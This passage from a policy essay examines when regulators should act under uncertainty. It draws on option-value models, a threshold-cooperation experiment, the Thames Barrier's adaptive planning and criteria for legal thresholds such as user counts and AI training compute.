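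Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour the policy once the harm reached $16. At $20, the benefits are worth $2.5 billion, a net gain of $0.5 billion. But the option to adopt the policy later is worth $0.78 billion, so the regulator does better by waiting until the harm reaches $32. If the harm fluctuated by 40% a year, the threshold would be about $60. Uncertainty raises the threshold in this model because adopting the policy commits society to its whole cost, while a short delay adds only a little pollution.

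These figures use Pindyck's solution for harm proportional to the amount of pollutant, which *A remark on R.S. Pindyck* confirms. The same note shows that his solution for harm that grows with the square of the amount is wrong.

Pindyck's result depends on the policy costing the same whenever the regulator adopts it, but entrenchment raises the cost each year. If the cost in his example rose by 9% with each year of delay, the critical harm would fall from $32 to $20, and the regulator should act at once. That rate is plausible because British electricity supply per head grew about as fast in the two decades after 1925.

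*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology whose adoption may be irreversible. Firms in each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some sectors can't switch back, and the damage depends on how capable the technology is. Society learns about the risk by waiting, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

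In their example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is, the harm appears after 20 years on average, half the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it, and the yearly damage is one to five times what they produce. Full adoption takes about 40 years on the best path if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. The technology that raises growth more should be adopted more slowly because potential damage grows with its capabilities, while a short delay sacrifices little over the long run.

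These adoption times depend partly on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the old and new technologies are equally good in the first year, under which an early adopter takes a risk for almost no gain. Their formula implies that no sector should adopt for roughly the first 18 years in the slower case, or the first nine in the faster one. A new technology that was already much better than the old one would justify an earlier start. If damages are small relative to output, the main result reverses, and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

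Acemoglu and Lensman's most debatable assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that society may learn more from early use, which would favour trying the technology in a few sectors. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the model's parameters with any confidence.

| Model | What people can't undo | Where information comes from | Advice under uncertainty |
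|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow and Fisher | Developing the land | Time | Develop less now |
| Pindyck | The cost of the policy and, partly, the pollution | Changing estimates of harm | Regulate later |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Adoption, in some sectors | Years without disaster | Adopt gradually |

The choice between these models depends on whether the rule or the technology is harder to undo. A duty to publish user numbers or submit to an audit is easy to withdraw, so the argument for early action is stronger. A rule that forces households to replace equipment fits Pindyck's model much better, although delay also increases the amount of equipment they must replace. Some light rules become permanent, as Section 230 has, so an authority shouldn't assume that a rule is easy to withdraw just because it is easy to write.

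### What happens when nobody knows where the threshold is

These models have a single planner. When several governments or companies must each give something up, an uncertain threshold can also make them unwilling to cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten.

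Each student could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. The students first made a non-binding proposal for a group target and a non-binding pledge of their own contribution, then bought their chips. A computerised wheel drew the threshold afterwards from a range everybody knew.

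The average threshold was always 150 chips, and only the width of the range changed. In the table, "safe" means that a group bought enough chips to be sure of avoiding the loss. In the first row, where the threshold was known, it means that the group reached it.

| Threshold | Groups safe, out of 10 | Students who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
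| 145–155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 | 18% |

In the 145–155 case, the other six groups had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the 140–160 case, every group failed, although the ten people in each group needed only five more chips in total to be safe than in the 145–155 case.

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp change between a range of ten chips and a range of 20. Suppose everyone else is doing their part to reach the top of the range. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, the price less the €0.05 it would have returned. With a range of ten chips, holding back adds a 10% chance of losing €15, an average loss of €1.50, so it is better to buy the chip. With a range of 20 chips, the average loss is only €0.75, so it is better to hold back. The saving and the average loss are equal at a range of 15.8 chips.

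Earlier experiments found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. This suggests that parties to an agreement may gain more from setting a clear numerical threshold than from arguing over how bad crossing it would be.

The dividing line in the experiment depends on the €15 loss and the price of chips, so it doesn't show how accurate a forecast of adoption must be. A loss ten times as large would put the line at a range ten times as wide. The players were students with equal resources who played once for real money, while governments are unequal, negotiate repeatedly and can punish one another. A national legislature can also compel companies to comply, which removes much of the temptation to hold back, so the results are more relevant to voluntary agreements and treaties than to national laws.

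Researchers disagree about whether an uncertain threshold helps. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate less than groups facing a known one, but more than groups with no threshold. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that climate tipping points are too uncertain and abstract to trigger action or set goals for governance. Both papers are compatible with using a number that negotiators choose themselves, which can be exact even if nobody knows where the danger begins.

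Better forecasting is unlikely to be enough. Barrett and Dannenberg note that early warnings of a tipping point can be false or fail to appear, and tend to arrive late. They favour enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer.

### Acting in steps

A regulator who can act in steps can take some now and leave others for later. Pindyck also considers emissions cuts that become more expensive as they go deeper. With the same 20% fluctuation as before, by his formula the first and cheapest cuts are worth making when the harm reaches $24 a ton, and the last ones only at about $40. A regulator forced to make all the cuts at once would wait until $32.

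London's flood defences are a working example. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, protects the city from storm surges, but nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan divides the century into phases. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that officials check indicators every five years, including sea-level projections, the condition of the defences and the number of homes at risk. They update the plan every ten years.

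According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the first full update to the plan brought forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the decision on the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. Planners now allow 10 to 15 years of preparation for defences downstream, up from five. These changes corrected the lead time as well as the forecast, and all of them meant starting earlier.

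The plan still depends on a forecast, though a less demanding one. In 2023 the agency expected to need the replacement by 2070. Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that officials have since told ministers it may be needed between 2050 and 2060, because the gates are closing more often than planned. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance.

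The 2023 timetable left 30 years between the decision and the finished barrier. With the same gap, a barrier due in 2060 needs a decision by 2030, and one due in 2050 needed it in 2020. The IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* gives the cost as at least £20 billion, so deciding much too early would also have been expensive. Monitoring has at least revealed the problem while there is still time to act.

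A technology whose adoption grows at a rate of 0.6 a year needs a review at least every year, so legislators can't simply copy the five-year cycle. While adoption is far below its ceiling, it grows about 20-fold in five years and about 80% in one.

### Powers ready in advance, and a date as a backstop

Preparing regulatory powers early reduces the need for a forecast more than any improvement in curve-fitting would. If a legislature has already passed the rule, settled the definitions and funded the staff, the lead time may shrink to the few months between a published count and compliance.

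| Growth rate a year | Trigger with three years' lead time | Trigger with six months' lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 29% of the ceiling | 46% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 39% |

Here too, control comes too late once the technology reaches half its ceiling. With three years' lead time, the correct trigger is almost five times as high at the slowest growth rate as at the fastest. With six months' lead time, it ranges only from 39% to 46% of the ceiling, so a mistake about growth does little harm. The higher trigger also subjects fewer technologies to a rule they never needed.

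Prepared powers can become outdated, as the 1984 cable power did while satellite television grew outside its scope. They also don't help if officials hesitate to use them. Adding a fixed date addresses some of these problems. If a rule applies on a date or at a threshold, whichever comes first, the threshold protects against unexpectedly fast growth, and the date protects against missing data, disputed counts and companies that stay just below the number. The American digital television law instead used whichever came later.

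The unequal-cost rule can supply the date. In the 2034 example, where acting too late does nine times as much harm as acting too early, the regulation would take force by June 2031 even if nobody could agree on a count of households. The drawback is that it would also apply to a technology that had stalled at 3% of homes. The legislature can limit this problem by attaching only light duties to the date, such as publishing user numbers, and keeping heavier duties for the threshold. It can also let the regulator postpone the date, provided the regulator publishes its reasons each time.

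*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends regulation with regular review as the default for emerging technologies, because early information is poor and the technology keeps changing. The law needs to set a date for the review. The European Commission has the power to revise its AI training threshold, but the law sets no date for it to do so.

A review works better if it examines the lead time and the cost ratio as well as the number. Officials who have just designated their first few companies know far more about how long designation takes than the legislators who guessed at it.

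### Tests of a defensible threshold

No threshold in a law will be exactly right, so lawmakers need one they can defend when the forecast behind it turns out to be wrong. Five tests follow from the cases and the arithmetic.

1. **Measurable.** An outsider can check the number, using a definition that legislators settled before companies knew which side of it they would fall on.
2. **Linked to the harm.** The harm, or the difficulty of controlling it, grows as the number grows.
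3. **Hard to game.** Staying below the number would cost a company real business.
4. **Early enough.** Adoption crosses the number at least one full lead time before the latest acceptable level, even at the fast end of the forecast.
5. **Revisable.** Someone has the power to change the number, a date by which to consider it and a duty to publish the reasons.

The table applies them to four real thresholds.

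| Threshold | Measurable | Linked to the harm | Hard to game | Early enough | Revisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of homes with access subscribe to cable (US, 1984) | No, sources disagreed widely | Partly | No, operators held the data | No, it never took effect | Only by a new law |
| 45 million monthly users (EU) | Mostly, from companies' own counts | Yes, for harms that grow with reach | Partly | Only if officials act quickly | Partly, since it follows the EU's population |
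| 10^25 training calculations (EU) | Partly, definitions are disputed | Weakly, and less each year | Partly, since models can gain ability in other ways | Yes, before release | Yes, but with no deadline |
| $500 million of yearly revenue (California) | Yes | Weakly | Mostly | No, it applies a year late | Only by a new law |

None of the four measures passes every test, and the tests conflict. Training compute is available early but is weakly linked to harm, while user numbers are more closely linked to harm but arrive late. A law can use both, with training compute as a first filter and user numbers as the trigger for the expensive duties. Officials can then use what they learn from the filter to help set the user threshold.

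Whether companies will game a rule is the hardest test to judge in advance, because they respond to it only once it exists. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* suggests that when companies may find a way around a rule, regulators should prepare to cope with harm as well as try to prevent it. Regulators can watch for companies that cluster just below a threshold. If the largest services all report 44 million users, lowering the threshold to 40 million will probably produce a new cluster at 39 million, so the regulator would do better to change what it counts.
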